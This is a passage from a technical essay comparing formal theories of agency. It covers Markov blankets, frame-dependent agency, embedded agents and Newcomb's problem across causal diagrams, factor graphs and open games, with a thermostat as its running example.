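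The opposite objection is that this flexibility lets anything count as rational. The definition puts no conditions on the best-response relation, so a heater jammed on can be modelled as a player who finds "on" acceptable in every context. A modeller can respond by fixing the selection function first and then changing the context, much as Kenton and colleagues change the mechanisms in a causal model. The finished thermostat again fails as a maximiser of warmth, because it keeps the same rule when the heater starts to cool the room. The jammed heater still passes as a player with an unusual preference, but describing it that way adds no predictions to the statement that the heater is always on.

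Beliefs are a harder problem. CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, a proposal for research on AI safety, treats a thermostat as an extreme case of a system with preferences, which its designer or user imposes. It suggests building neural networks whose structure provably makes them act on the designer's chosen preferences. But it concedes that an agent acts on its own model of the world, so the guarantee would be only as good as that model.

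The same gap exists in a basic open game, where the best-response test uses the actual payoffs of moves. Suppose Ida wants warmth but wrongly believes that the heater cools the room. She leaves it off, which the test counts as a mistake. A modeller can represent her belief by adding a piece, like the fuel meter, that replaces the actual payoffs with the ones she expects. Leaving the heater off is then her best response. But the same piece would describe someone who understands the heater and prefers the cold.

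## Is the boundary of an agent discovered or chosen?

A modeller who uses open games builds the arena first and then assigns its decisions to players. Capucci and colleagues concluded that agency is a property of the model. By contrast, Karl Friston's free energy principle, the source of active inference, suggests that anything that persists has a boundary of its own, which an observer can find in the statistics.

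*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) argues that if forces act only over short distances, distant parts of a system can affect each other only through the parts in between. Those in-between parts form a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary between an inside and an outside. If the share of time the system spends in each state also settles down in the long run, the inside will appear to have beliefs about the outside and to act on them. Friston concludes that such boundaries, and the lifelike behaviour that goes with them, are almost inevitable.

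### A blanket around the thermostat

Knowing the state of a Markov blanket makes the inside independent of the outside. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and *b* for the blanket, the condition is

*p*(μ, η | *b*) = *p*(μ | *b*) × *p*(η | *b*).

Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket for diagrams without cycles, where the arrows show what is in a variable's blanket. The blanket contains the variable's direct causes (parents), its direct effects (children) and the other direct causes of those effects (co-parents). Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside affects directly, and active states, which it does not. The outside affects the inside through the sensory states, and the inside affects the outside through the active ones.

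To find a blanket in the thermostat, we have to divide the device more finely. Suppose a sensor produces a reading, a relay holds the setting, and a heater is either on or off. The room affects the reading, which affects the relay, which affects the heater, which affects the room. Suppose also that each part occasionally makes a random error, so that none is a perfect copy of the one before. Someone who knows the reading and whether the heater is on learns nothing more about the relay from the room's temperature. The reading and the heater therefore form a blanket around the relay, with the reading as its sensory state and the heater as its active state.

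The same system has other blankets. If we count the heater as internal, the warm air leaving it can serve as the active state, and the boundary moves outwards. We can use the equation to check whether a proposed set of variables is a blanket, but more than one set can satisfy it.

### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, distinguish Pearl blankets, which are features of a model, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be features of the world. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map, which don't exist in the landscape, and Friston blankets to the rivers, which do. They argue that researchers have moved from one kind to the other without saying so. For example, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, say that a blanket defines a system's boundaries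 "in a statistical sense", and also that every living system has one. *Multiscale integration* (2019) identifies a cell's blanket with its outer membrane.

Friston's main demonstration was a simulated "primordial soup" of particles that affect each other at short range. He recorded which particles affected which, labelled the eight most densely connected ones as internal, and found their parents, children and co-parents. These formed a shell around the eight, much like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that such a shell is to be expected when particles are densely packed and affect only their neighbours. The result also depended on Friston's choice to count electrochemical influences but not mechanical ones, and on his threshold for calling two particles connected.

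Co-parents cause another problem. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the hammer makes neurons in the spine fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire, so the hammer is a co-parent of the command. That puts the hammer in the command's blanket, and Friston's rules classify it as one of the patient's sensory states. Leaving co-parents out would avoid this, but the remaining variables would no longer guarantee independence. The thermostat has the same problem if someone can also switch the heater on by hand, because that person's hand is then in the relay's blanket.

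A critic could object that the diagram is too crude, since the hammer hits a tendon and reaches the neurons only through several further steps. Bruineberg and colleagues accept this, but point out that a modeller can always add another step. The last cause before the brain could be the skin, a nerve or the chemicals at the nearest synapse. The blanket's location therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the chain, which in turn depends on the data and the question.

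Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful but too sharp, and prefer a continuum between a useful device and a real feature. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the body.

### Does the mathematics hold?

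Even someone who accepts blankets as real features has to say which mathematical condition defines them. Friston's 2013 paper requires that internal and external states never directly change each other. Later papers require the equation above to hold for the system's long-run statistics. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) proves that neither condition implies the other.

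Their counterexamples are systems of linear equations, but a thermostat with a memory is also a counterexample. Suppose a room stays warm or cold for weeks at a time and spends half its time in each state. The sensor is wrong on 10% of readings, and the thermostat stores its previous reading. The room affects this memory only through the sensor, so the device meets the condition on influence. But when the current reading is "warm", the probability that the room is warm is 0.99 if the stored reading is also "warm" and only 0.5 if it is "cold". The memory contains information about the room that the current reading lacks, so the device fails the statistical condition. This is awkward for the realist, because the information that makes the memory useful also makes the device fail. Including all past readings in the blanket would fix this, and some versions of the theory do define blankets over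 histories.

A device that copies each day's coin toss into its memory overnight illustrates the reverse case. Every toss affects the memory directly, but today's memory contains yesterday's toss, which is independent of today's.

Biehl and colleagues also found counterexamples to the last step in Friston's argument, from blankets to beliefs. For some systems that meet both conditions, no assignment of beliefs to the internal states makes their motion reduce free energy. If the beliefs may also depend on the sensory and active states, an assignment always exists, but for trivial reasons. Biehl and colleagues left open whether someone could repair the argument.

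Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, found the required statistics in only a very narrow class of linear systems with weakly connected parts and random noise. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces the original optimism to diagrams without cycles, where missing arrows guarantee independence. That guarantee does not apply to an agent and its surroundings, because they affect each other in a loop.

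### The replies, and a test

*Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021), a reply to Biehl and colleagues, accepts some of their points but denies that any of them undermines the principle. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel agree with Aguilera and colleagues that earlier papers were ambiguous about how a system's most probable state moves, but say the critics misread the role of free energy.

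*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concedes that blankets are rare or hard to construct in small systems but maintains that they are everywhere in large ones. It also applies the principle to "things", which it defines as having blankets. That definition protects the principle from counterexamples, but it leaves open whether a particular organism is a thing in this sense.

Friston said that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas continually carries its surface away. Critics pointed out that organisms also exchange matter with their surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes this problem to an earlier focus on static blankets, and proposes blankets that can move.

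Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested the statistical condition directly. The Gray–Scott equations describe two chemicals that react and diffuse. In simulations they produce spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die. Pearson measured the concentration inside and just outside each spot, about 96,000 times in total, and tested whether the two were independent given the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge.

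Conditioning on the flow raised the information shared by the inside and the outside from 0.075 nats to 0.130, rather than reducing it to zero (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The same thing happens with a window. The heat lost through it depends on the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so someone who knows the heat loss can work out one temperature from the other, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. When Pearson conditioned on the concentrations at the edge instead of the flow, the shared information fell to 0.061 nats, still far from zero.

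Pearson then conditioned on the flow and on a band of the surrounding fluid, and measured what the inside of a spot, which has a radius of about 21 pixels, still shared with the fluid beyond the band. For comparison, Pearson did the same for disks of equal size placed where there was no spot.

| Width of band (pixels) | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
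| Empty disks (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The negative figures are estimation noise. A band about as thick as a spot's radius works as a blanket, as the theory's defenders would expect, but the empty disks also have blankets, and theirs are thinner. Short-range forces therefore produce blankets around any patch of the fluid, so having one doesn't distinguish a spot from its surroundings. Pearson had to find the spots first, by their chemical concentration.

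The test covers one chemical model at one setting, and its equations lack the random noise that Friston's theory assumes. Its result still fits the more modest view of blankets in *A Matter of Time* (2026), a general theory of agency. The paper uses blankets to redescribe systems it has already identified by how they organise and control themselves, and does not claim that everything with a blanket is alive or an agent.

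### Four ways to depend on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency cannot be measured until an observer has made some choices. They say that a system has agency if a boundary separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its outputs to pursue that goal. The observer must make a decision about each condition, and these four decisions, which they call arbitrary, make up a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave an exact definition of frames and a proof to later work.

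Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the track. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other, and observers in both frames agree on whether the passenger walks into the door. Whether someone is tall is relative in a different way, because it depends on a cut-off we choose, and moving the cut-off doesn't change the person's height. Not all four conditions for agency are relative in the way velocity is.

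An agent's boundary most resembles a frame of reference in physics. Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They also cite a learning program whose boundary could enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Some things, such as the best policy, change with the boundary, just as speed changes with the frame. But there are rules for converting between descriptions. Cartesian frames, for example, have operations that can move a heater into or out of the agent.

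Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on the choice of causal variables, as Kenton and colleagues found with the thermometer and its blueprint. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. If a modeller left out the ball, the wall would seem to fall by itself, but the model could not predict what would happen if the operator stopped the ball. Observers can choose their variables, but some choices prevent them from answering questions that other choices would let them answer. For some pairs of models, causal abstraction also provides a rule for converting between them.

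The comparison with velocity fails for goals. Abel and colleagues observe that a broken thermostat whose output never changes from 20 degrees can be said to want 20 degrees, and a rock to want to roll downhill. Every behaviour also fits a system that wants nothing in particular, and no formula converts "wants to roll downhill" into "wants nothing". Ascribing a goal is more like choosing a cut-off for "tall", because observers can agree on everything the rock does and still disagree about whether to call it goal-directed.

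Observers can still compare the goals they attribute to a system by what those goals predict. A goal that fits every behaviour predicts nothing. If a device has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, it should heat more when someone opens a window, which a working thermostat does and a stuck one does not. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we treat something as having goals when that helps us to understand it. Observers still have to decide how much a goal must help before they count it.

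Adaptation is the least troubling case of frame dependence. The thermostat changes its setting whenever the temperature changes, but it never changes its rule. Two observers may disagree about whether to call it adaptive while agreeing on both facts. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Once the observers specify what is adapting to what, they can disagree only about whether to use the word "adaptive".

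The argument also leaves room for systems that count as agents in every reasonable frame, because Abel and colleagues claim variously that frames can disagree about "nearly all" systems, about "many", or about some. An observer might need a frame to measure anything and still get the same answer in every frame. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, treat the boundary between agent and environment as part of the design of an experiment. They propose that researchers should eventually check whether results hold across all plausible boundaries. The restriction to plausible boundaries matters because if the allowed frames include one in which no change counts as adaptation, nothing is an agent in all of them.

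### Stable layers

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti make agency relative to the theory used to describe a system. They define an agent as a system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. A system needs parts to do this, so an atom might be an agent in a theory that describes its particles, but not in one that treats it as indivisible. Ants can be agents, and so can the anthill, depending on the scale.

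*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives choices of this kind more structure by separating agenthood from agency. Agenthood requires a layer of description in which something persists and has an interface where actions are possible. Agency requires that different actions at that interface lead to different futures outside it. In Tsiokos's simulations, an object moves around a ring, uses up a limited budget as it acts, and suffers random damage. Tsiokos looks for states from which the object can stay safe forever, whatever random events occur, by taking actions its budget allows. When the object could not repair itself but actions still used up the budget, there were no such states. By this standard there was no lasting agent, although the object could still move.

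Tsiokos measures agency by empowerment, the largest amount of information that a choice of actions can transmit to the outside world. Someone who can set the heater in the running example has an empowerment of about 0.40 bits over the next temperature, less than one bit because the room doesn't always respond. A system with only one possible action has an empowerment of zero, however much it moves.

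This measure can expose a badly drawn boundary. Suppose a landlord's timer runs the heater, and the buttons on the thermostat do nothing. Someone who mistakes the timer's schedule for the thermostat's choices will calculate 0.40 bits of control when the true figure is zero. Moving the boundary to include the timer still gives zero, because the timer has only one schedule. To get 0.40 bits legitimately, the modeller has to include the landlord. Tsiokos calls mistaking a schedule for choices the schedule trap, and demonstrates it with a toy system in which the wrong model gives one bit and the right model gives zero.

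The results still depend on which variables count as outside, how much detail the layer includes and how far ahead the observer looks. Tsiokos regards these choices as part of specifying the layer. Once the layer is specified, the modeller can discover that it contains no agent, or that the agent's control was an illusion. Tsiokos doesn't claim to have shown anything about goals.

### A boundary between levels

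Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reject the assumption, shared by most of this work, that the boundary lies between the agent and its surroundings. They object that when researchers model both as Moore machines, the mathematics doesn't distinguish them. The same is true of polynomial functors, in which the thermostat and the room have the same interface. They think a theory of agency should explain how an agent starts an action, rather than just passing on an outside influence.

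Ohmura and colleagues put the boundary between two levels of one system. The lower level contains both the agent's body and its environment, and changes continuously. The upper level contains equations that the lower level adjusts to satisfy. For example, if the lower level includes the adjustable connections of two neural networks, *X* and *Y*, the upper level might specify that *XY* = *YX*, meaning that applying the networks in either order gives the same result. Any difference between the two sides is an error, which the lower level reduces by adjusting the connections. Ohmura and colleagues identify the "I" with a separate rule at the upper level that changes which equation is in force.

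A rough household analogy is a controller that keeps the bedroom as warm as the hall, and sometimes switches to matching the kitchen instead. The heater adjusts the temperature, and the program that picks which room to match corresponds to the "I". Switching the target room doesn't immediately change the bedroom's temperature, but it creates an error that the heater then works to remove.

The upper level needs its own rule. If it only summarised the lower level, as an average summarises many temperature readings, a modeller could replace it with the lower-level quantities and still predict everything. Ohmura and colleagues prove this and conclude that such a summary has no causal influence of its own.

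They are right about Moore machines, but describing both systems in the same way lets a modeller test for a difference between them instead of assuming one. Tsiokos tests for it in simulations using empowerment, and Kenton and colleagues test for it in causal models by checking which rule responds to a change in the other mechanisms.

A modeller can also write the two-level system as a single Moore machine that behaves identically and whose state includes both the connections and the equation in force. Ohmura and colleagues would answer that reproducing behaviour doesn't explain the mechanism behind it, which is a fair reason to keep the levels separate. But a real device has to store the current equation physically, and a modeller could describe that storage at the lower level. The boundary between the levels therefore also depends partly on the modeller.

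### What a better formalism could settle

Some of these disputes are mathematical. Biehl and colleagues settled one by proving that two definitions of a blanket differ. A theorem about large systems with realistic connections could settle whether blankets become common as systems grow. The frame-dependence thesis needs a definition of a frame, rules for converting between frames, and a list of what stays the same across frames. Researchers could then prove that a given system is an agent in every frame of a certain class, or that no system is an agent in every frame of that class.

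They would still have to choose the class. A theorem about independence also can't show that it is wrong to count the doctor's hammer among the patient's sensory states. Bruineberg and colleagues can call that classification counterintuitive only because they already have an idea of where a patient ends.

The purpose of a description can sometimes decide where an agent's boundary lies. Suppose a heater starts a fire, and its owner claims on the thermostat's warranty. Engineers for both sides could agree on every variable, every probability and the effect of every intervention, and still disagree about whether the heater is part of the thermostat, because for this claim that depends on the warranty's terms.

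## Which formalisms can describe an agent that is part of its own world?

Engineers can choose where to draw a thermostat's boundary because they stand outside the system they are describing. An agent reasoning about its own situation cannot stand outside it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her decision is itself a fact about that world.

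An embedded agent such as Emmy has four features. It has no well-defined inputs and outputs. It is smaller than its world, so it can't store a complete model of that world. It can reason about and improve itself. It is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings. The thermostat also has this last feature. A fire in the room would melt its circuits, and neither "cold" nor "warm" describes that input.

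AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, has none of these features. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so none of those environments contains it. In the formalisms compared here, a modeller can keep the agent within the size limit by giving it few states, but it is harder to do without a fixed boundary and a free choice of action.

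### Choosing when you know what you will choose

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants only money. If it can work out from its own program that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero. To calculate its expected payoff given that it takes the $5, it would then have to divide by zero.

An agent that uses logic to reason about its own actions can choose the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, and otherwise takes the $10. Let *S* be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of *S*, it would take the $5. The second half of *S* would then be true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and an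 "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. A proof of *S* would therefore make *S* true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *S*. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

An agent that occasionally acts at random would experience both options, but it would only learn what happens when it acts unpredictably. For example, an employer who can read a job applicant's program might still hire an applicant that would steal only as a rare random choice, but not one whose policy is to steal.

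These difficulties don't arise for someone who looks at the problem from outside. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who writes down a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". An influence diagram has such a hole where the decision rule is missing, and an open game's context is the world around such a hole. The modeller still has to specify what else changes when a different choice fills the hole.

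### Two calculations for one problem

Newcomb's problem tests this. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

One calculation treats the act as evidence about the prediction:

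- closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000;
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory treats the act as an intervention, which does not change the prediction. If the closed box is full with probability *p*, taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Evidential decision theory instead treats the act as evidence about the prediction, so the probability that the box is full depends on which act is chosen.

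*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) explains that actions need special treatment because probabilities describe how the world normally behaves, and an action disturbs it. But an embedded agent's choices are part of that normal behavior, and the predictor relied on them.

An agent can also go wrong by treating its own acts as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) examines this error in sequence models, which learn to continue a record of events. Suppose a model learns from a plumber who knows which of two pipes is blocked. If the model picks the left pipe at random and treats its choice as evidence, it will conclude that the left pipe is blocked. Treating the choice as an intervention avoids the mistake, but requires knowing what causes what.

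*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless argues for agents that predict their own actions and their observations together. Such an agent can use what it knows about itself to predict others like it. How the model chooses is related to how a similar agent behaves, but not to whether the pipe is blocked, so an inference that is a delusion about the pipe can be knowledge about the other agent.

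### Setting the act or the policy

In an influence diagram of Newcomb's problem where the act is the decision, arrows run from the act and the prediction to the payoff. No arrow connects the act and the prediction, because neither causes the other, so the diagram has no place to record the predictor's 99% accuracy.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a mechanism variable for the agent's decision rule, or policy. The policy affects both the act and the prediction, which the predictor bases on how the agent decides. Setting the act cuts the arrow from policy to act, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Setting the policy instead changes both act and prediction, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

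*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) recommends a choice of the second kind. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor's model of the agent also computes. It compares the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky's earlier *Timeless Decision Theory* also represented the decision-maker as a computation in a causal diagram.

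Both interventions correspond to experiments. MacDermott and colleagues describe assigning acts at random to similar agents, in a way the predictor can't foresee. This experiment would show a $1,000 advantage for taking both boxes. Researchers could instead assign policies before the predictor makes its prediction, and would then find a $979,000 advantage for taking one box. Both sides can accept these results but disagree about which experiment is more like making a choice. The first experiment requires an outsider whom the predictor didn't foresee, and an embedded agent is not such an outsider. But someone who favours taking both boxes can reply that it is too late for the second experiment once the agent is looking at boxes that have already been filled.

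Two variants show what else the modeller has to settle. In the first, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. In the second, two agents with the same program play a prisoner's dilemma. MacDermott and colleagues work out these verdicts:

| What the agent evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical twins |
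|---|---|---|---|
| Act, as evidence | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Act, as an intervention | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Policy, as a physical intervention | one box | one box | defect |
| Policy, as a logical intervention | one box | one box | cooperate |

A physical intervention changes the program in only one twin's machine. Functional decision theory instead uses logical interventions, which change what the program does wherever it runs, so both twins change. However, nobody knows how to discover the arrows of a logical diagram by experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

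### One factor, two games

A factor graph can represent the predictor's accuracy without a policy variable. If the two acts are equally likely beforehand, a single factor can join the act to the prediction, with a value of 0.495 for each of the two matching pairs and 0.005 for each mismatched pair. When the modeller clamps the act to "one box", message passing gives a 99% chance of a full box, so ordinary inference on the graph reproduces the evidential calculation.

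Planning as inference is less reliable here because its answer depends on which variable is clamped. Clamping the closed box to "full" gives taking one box a probability of 0.99, but clamping the payoff to its highest value, $1,001,000, makes taking both boxes certain, because only someone who takes both can get that much.

To calculate the effect of an intervention, the modeller has to give the factor a direction, although its four numbers are the same in either direction. *Modeling Discrete Interventional Data using Directed Cyclic Graphical Models* (2012) interprets an arrow as a dependence that survives intervention on the variable at its start but not on the one at its end. If the arrow runs from the act to the prediction, setting the act preserves the link, and taking one box is worth $990,000. If it runs from the prediction to the act, setting the act breaks the link, so taking one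 box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that these are two different games. In one, the agent sets the probability of each act, and the predictor sets the probability of each prediction given the act. In the other, the predictor sets the probability of each prediction, and the agent chooses independently of it. They prove that the two games are incompatible. For example, if the agent tosses a fair coin and the predictor is still right 99% of the time, the agent takes one box in 99% of the cases where the predictor expected it and in 1% of the others, so the choice depends on the prediction, which the second game rules out. Only an agent that always makes the same choice avoids this conflict.

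They conclude that the paradox comes from specifying the game carelessly. This explains how two sound principles of game theory can seem to conflict, but an agent facing the boxes still has to decide which game it is in.

The factor also leaves out why the act and the prediction are linked. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If people with the lesion nearly always smoked and others almost never did, the factor could have the same numbers as in Newcomb's problem. Causal and functional decision theorists agree that the agent should smoke. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) says that Newcomb's predictor creates an "information link" between actions and hidden states. The lesion creates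 one too, but changing the agent's policy would change the prediction and not the lesion. A diagram with a policy variable can represent this difference.

### The predictor as a player

If the context of an open game contains a box that is already full or already empty, taking both boxes is the best response in either case. But a context can be any function from moves to payoffs, so the modeller could instead assign $990,000 to taking one box and $11,000 to taking both. The modeller's choice of context therefore determines which move is best before anyone plays.

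It is more informative to build the predictor as a piece of the game. Its prediction comes before the act but has to match it, so the modeller needs a player of the kind Bolt and colleagues studied, like the clerk who tried to match the heater's switch. Suppose this player writes down a prediction, and a slip reverses it 1% of the time. As with the clerk, the note stays fixed while the agent considers changing its move:

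| Note | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| "One box" | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| "Both boxes" | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The agent does better by taking both boxes regardless of the note, so in the only equilibrium the predictor expects it to take both, and the agent gets $11,000 on average.

Open games with agency can also express the policy-level causal diagram in their own notation. One player's strategy can feed several places in the arena, so the modeller can send a copy to the predictor. Changing the strategy then changes both the act and the prediction, and the player takes one box.

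### How much the language decides

A modeller can therefore get either answer from causal diagrams, factor graphs or open games, but the simplest way of writing the problem differs in its answer from one language to another. The better choice is to take both boxes in a causal diagram with the act as its decision, or in an open game with the predictor as a second player, but to take one box in a factor graph with a clamped act. The answer depends on whether the prediction changes when the modeller varies the choice. In each language the modeller must decide this before calculating anything, and that decision settles much of the argument between decision theories.

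The same decision theory can give different answers in different formalisms. MacDermott and colleagues find that an agent following evidential decision theory takes both transparent boxes, whereas *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), which writes decision problems as string diagrams, finds that the agent takes only one. The wording of the prediction also matters. If the predictor predicted the act and showed the agent the result, an agent could decide to do the opposite, and no accurate prediction would exist. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making predictions depend on the agent's policy.

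Coalgebras can also make precise what it means for the predictor in Newcomb's problem to be fair. Defenders of taking both boxes say that the predictor merely rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it responds only to what an agent will do, not to how the agent decides. In coalgebraic terms, a predictor is fair in this sense if it treats bisimilar agents alike. Someone who favours taking both boxes can accept this condition and still deny that the agent should take only one.

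### Putting the environment inside the agent

*Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) treats the agent as a higher-order function, which is a function that takes another function as its input. Here the input is the environment, which turns the agent's actions into observations. This reverses the picture of a world with a hole for the agent. The agent is in effect a Moore machine whose state is its memory, and plugging in the environment gives a map from the agent's old memory to its new one.

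Physicists use the same mathematical objects, called process functions, to study whether events need a fixed order. They treat experimenters as the functions that get plugged into the process function, which represents the spacetime around them. In Wilson's account, the process function represents the agent instead.

A process function must give exactly one consistent result for every function plugged into it. Suppose a room is warm exactly when its heater is on, and the thermostat's setting could depend on the reading it brings about. A thermostat that heats when the reading is cold would have no consistent reading, and one that heats when the reading is warm would have two. Wilson proves that an action can never depend on the observation it produces, because some environment would then allow two results. With this restriction, process functions with one input correspond exactly to deterministic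 agents, as long as agents that behave alike count as one.

Newcomb's problem remains unresolved in this language because the environment receives the agent's action but not its policy. The modeller can either store the box's contents in the environment's state beforehand or make them depend on the action, and these two options lead to the same two answers as before.

With several agents, the theory also allows strategies that have no definite order of action. In one game, three agents each see a bit and output a bit. If most of the bits seen are 0, each agent must output the bit of the neighbour on one side. If most are 1, each must output the opposite of the other neighbour's bit. In any definite order, some agent has to act knowing only its own bit, so the group can win at most three-quarters of the time. Wilson shows that a process function without a definite order wins every time. Such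 functions also describe time loops that avoid paradox. The theorem shows that these strategies are logically consistent, but it doesn't give ordinary agents a program to run, and Wilson leaves open how efficiently anyone could construct or learn them.

### Copies inside a computation

Wilson's agents still have fixed sets of actions and observations. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, has proposed including the agent's own calculation in the causal diagram. Each step of the calculation becomes a variable, and a program that runs in several places appears as several copies of one piece of the diagram. Wentworth calls these causal diagrams with symmetry. Because the pieces repeat, a short description can represent an infinite diagram.

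One example is a program that computes the factorial of *n* by multiplying *n* by the factorial of *n* − 1, stopping at 0. The factorial of 3 is 6, but someone can ask what the program would return for 5 if its result for 3 were 11. Replacing that value and recomputing the steps that depend on it gives 4 × 11 = 44 and then 5 × 44 = 220. The supposition contradicts arithmetic, but the question has a clear answer because it is about changing a step in a machine. An agent that knows it will take the $10 could ask in the same way what would happen if it took the $5.

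If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program, the program appears twice in the diagram. The modeller can overwrite the output of the agent's copy, which leaves the predictor's copy unchanged and favours taking both boxes, or change the part that the two copies share, which changes both copies and favours taking only one box. The diagram's symmetry shows that there are two copies, but the modeller still has to choose between these interventions.

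In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth looks for a reason to treat the copies together. Calling some code an agent means summarising it as something that maximises an objective, and ignoring how it calculates. Wentworth considers such a summary valid only if the ignored details of one component carry no further information about those of another. Two copies of a program share their details, so the summary can be valid only if it covers both. Wentworth admits a serious gap in the argument. The outcome depends only on what the copies do, so it is unclear why shared details should matter. The argument also doesn't cover two programs that came to behave alike independently.

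Another researcher doubted that opening the agent's black box was useful. They preferred incomplete models, which describe only some features of the world, together with a proper treatment of traps (mistakes an agent can't undo). They also objected that causal diagrams fit quantum physics badly. Wentworth replied that a diagram could represent the whole quantum state, though its parts wouldn't correspond neatly to everyday objects.

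For Wentworth, the central problem is how a small map inside the world can be used to answer questions about the world. Diagrams with symmetry can represent both the map and the world. Wentworth later began a software library, described in *Trace*, to store any program's computation as such a diagram, but didn't yet consider it stable enough to show. Newcomb's problem gives some support to the critic who objects to looking inside the agent, because the payoffs depend only on what the agent and the predictor do. The case for looking inside is stronger for an agent that repairs or modifies itself, because it needs a description of the parts it will change.

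## What is lost when a model is translated from one formalism to another?

In Newcomb's problem, the better choice was one box in a factor graph with a clamped act, but two boxes in a causal diagram with the act as its decision. Someone who converts one kind of model into another can therefore change its answer without noticing. A fully faithful translation would preserve four things:

- behaviour, so that both models make the same predictions when nobody interferes;
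- composition, so that translating two parts and joining the results gives the same model as joining the parts and translating the whole;
- interventions, so that every change someone could make to the original has a counterpart with the same effects;
- goals, so that a reader can still tell which parts of the system choose something, and what they aim at.

Gao (2022), in *Functorial Causal Models*, similarly requires any formalism for causation to cover interventions, support building models out of smaller ones, and make explicit how models relate to each other. Gao finds that structural causal models meet the first two requirements but only partly meet the third.

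### From arrows to factors

Suppose the heater and the cooler share a room, and a separate fair coin sets each machine. The causal diagram is *H* → *N* ← *C*, where *N* is the next temperature. The factor graph has one factor for each coin and one factor joining all three variables. It gives every combination of values the same probability as the causal diagram, so the translation preserves behaviour.

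The arrows also show that the two machines are independent, and that they may stop being independent once someone sees the temperature. If the room turns out warm, the heater was on with probability 0.86, and learning that the cooler was on too raises this to 0.92. The factor graph shows *H* and *C* only as two neighbours of the same factor. They are still independent because that factor's probabilities for "warm" and "cold" add up to 1 for every pair of settings, but a reader has to check the numbers to find this out.

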